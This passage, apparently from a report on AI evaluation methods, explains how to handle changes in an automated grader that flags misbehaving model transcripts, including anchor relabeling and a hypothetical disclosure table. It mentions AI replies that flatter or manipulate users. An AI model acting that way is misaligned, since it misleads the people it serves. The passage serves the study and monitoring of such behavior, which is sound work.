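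Human labels reflect the standards of the people who applied them at the time. Suppose raters in 2024 accepted some flattery that raters in 2027 would reject. A grader that follows the newer standard will disagree with the old labels and set off the anchor alarm. The alarm shows that the grader and the labels now differ, but not that the grader has become worse. Li therefore recommends relabeling the anchors from time to time.

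The developer should keep the old labels alongside the new ones, with dates, so that it can separate the effect of the new standard from that of the new grader. It can also ask new raters to label some old transcripts without seeing the earlier verdicts. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, publishes a check on how consistently people score its written answers from one round to the next. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports average agreement of 97% for fourth-grade mathematics, although the hardest item to score consistently averaged only 87% across countries. Those items have detailed scoring guides, so agreement would probably be lower on a question such as whether a reply was manipulative.

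### What to publish when the grader changes

Readers can interpret a change of grader if the developer publishes a short record of it. The table shows the minimum record, filled in for a hypothetical change between releases B and C.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Graders | Exact versions of the old and new graders, who hosts them, and the date of the change |
| Other settings | Same rubric, prompt, reasoning effort and threshold; new parser |
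| Double-scored transcripts | 4,000 from B and 2,000 from C, chosen at random |
| Unreadable verdicts | 3 from the old grader and 9 from the new one, replaced by other transcripts |
| Verdicts on B | Both flag 60, only the old grader flags 20, only the new grader flags 60, neither flags 3,860 |
| Shift in the rate on B | From 2.0% to 3.0%, an increase of 1.0 point, ±0.4 |
| Shift in the rate on C | From 1.6% to 2.7%, an increase of 1.1 points, ±0.6 |
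| Human review of disagreements on B | 45 of the new grader's 60 extra flags are correct, and 5 of the old grader's 20 |
| Anchor results | Each grader's sensitivity and specificity, with margins of error, the number of labels and the year of labeling |
| Treatment of old scores | Original and restated scores side by side, with the number of grader changes between them |

Readers can use the verdict counts to check the shift and its margin of error, which depends mainly on the 80 transcripts where the graders disagree. The human review found that each grader raised 15 false alarms that the other did not, so these cancel out. It also found that the new grader correctly flagged 45 transcripts that the old one missed, and the old one correctly flagged 5 that the new one missed. The net increase of 40 flags therefore comes from real misbehavior that the old grader missed, and B's original rate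 was too low.

The entry for unreadable verdicts comes from the reporting standard that Yang and colleagues propose. They ask for the number of items the parser could read, the rule for handling the rest, and the raw outputs, which would let outsiders apply a different parser or threshold later. If transcripts contain private or dangerous material, a developer could still publish the two graders' scores for each transcript without its text.

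If the old grader is no longer available and the developer has not kept the old transcripts, the developer cannot estimate the shift by double scoring. Human labels on both releases could still make the corrected rates comparable. Without those labels, the developer should end the old line on its chart and start a new one.
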